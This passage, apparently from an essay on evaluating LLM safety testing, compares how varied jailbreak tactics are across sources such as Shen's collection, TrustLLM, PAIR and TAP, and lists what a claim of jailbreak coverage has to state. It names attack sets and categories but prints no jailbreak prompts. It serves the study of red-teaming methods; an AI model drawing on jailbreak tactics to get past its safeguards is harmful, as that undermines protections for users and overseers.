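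Cluster counts are easier to compare between sources with samples of similar size. Shen's jailbreaks had 510 clusters, while the TrustLLM templates had 280 from slightly more mentions, so Shen's set seems more varied under this method. PAIR and TAP, another automated attack method, had 162 and 149 clusters from almost the same number of mentions, so they differ little in variety.

The users' prompts did contain more tactics each, averaging 6.26 compared with 4.64 for PAIR. This comparison doesn't have the same problem, because an average per prompt doesn't automatically grow with the number of prompts. However, Shen's jailbreaks averaged slightly more, at 6.57.

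### What a coverage claim has to state

"This evaluation covers the known jailbreak tactics" can't be checked as it stands. A reader would need to know:

- which taxonomy the testers used, which version of it, and at what level they counted
- whether a category counts as filled when testers try an attack, when they obtain a usable result or when an attack succeeds
- how many attacks and variants each category contains, and how testers chose them
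- which categories, hazards and kinds of attack the testers left out
- which models they tested, how many requests they used and how often the judge was wrong
- how evenly the attacks were spread, if the claim is about variety

Testers who make a claim about tactics that nobody has seen also need to describe how they collected their sample and report how many categories appeared only once. Without this information, a clean result is weak evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says more generally that failing to find risks through red-teaming doesn't show that they are low, especially when testers have limited access or resources.

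An adequate coverage claim for the MLCommons benchmark would need more detail than "all eight categories". It could state that version 1.0 has results for eleven single-prompt attacks, run at the strongest settings found in trials, and that these attacks cover seven of the eight categories and between seven and eleven of the 17 leaves of taxonomy version 0.7. It would add that testers applied the attacks to 264 requests spanning eleven hazards, on eight open-weight models, and that the judge's error rate on those answers is unknown.
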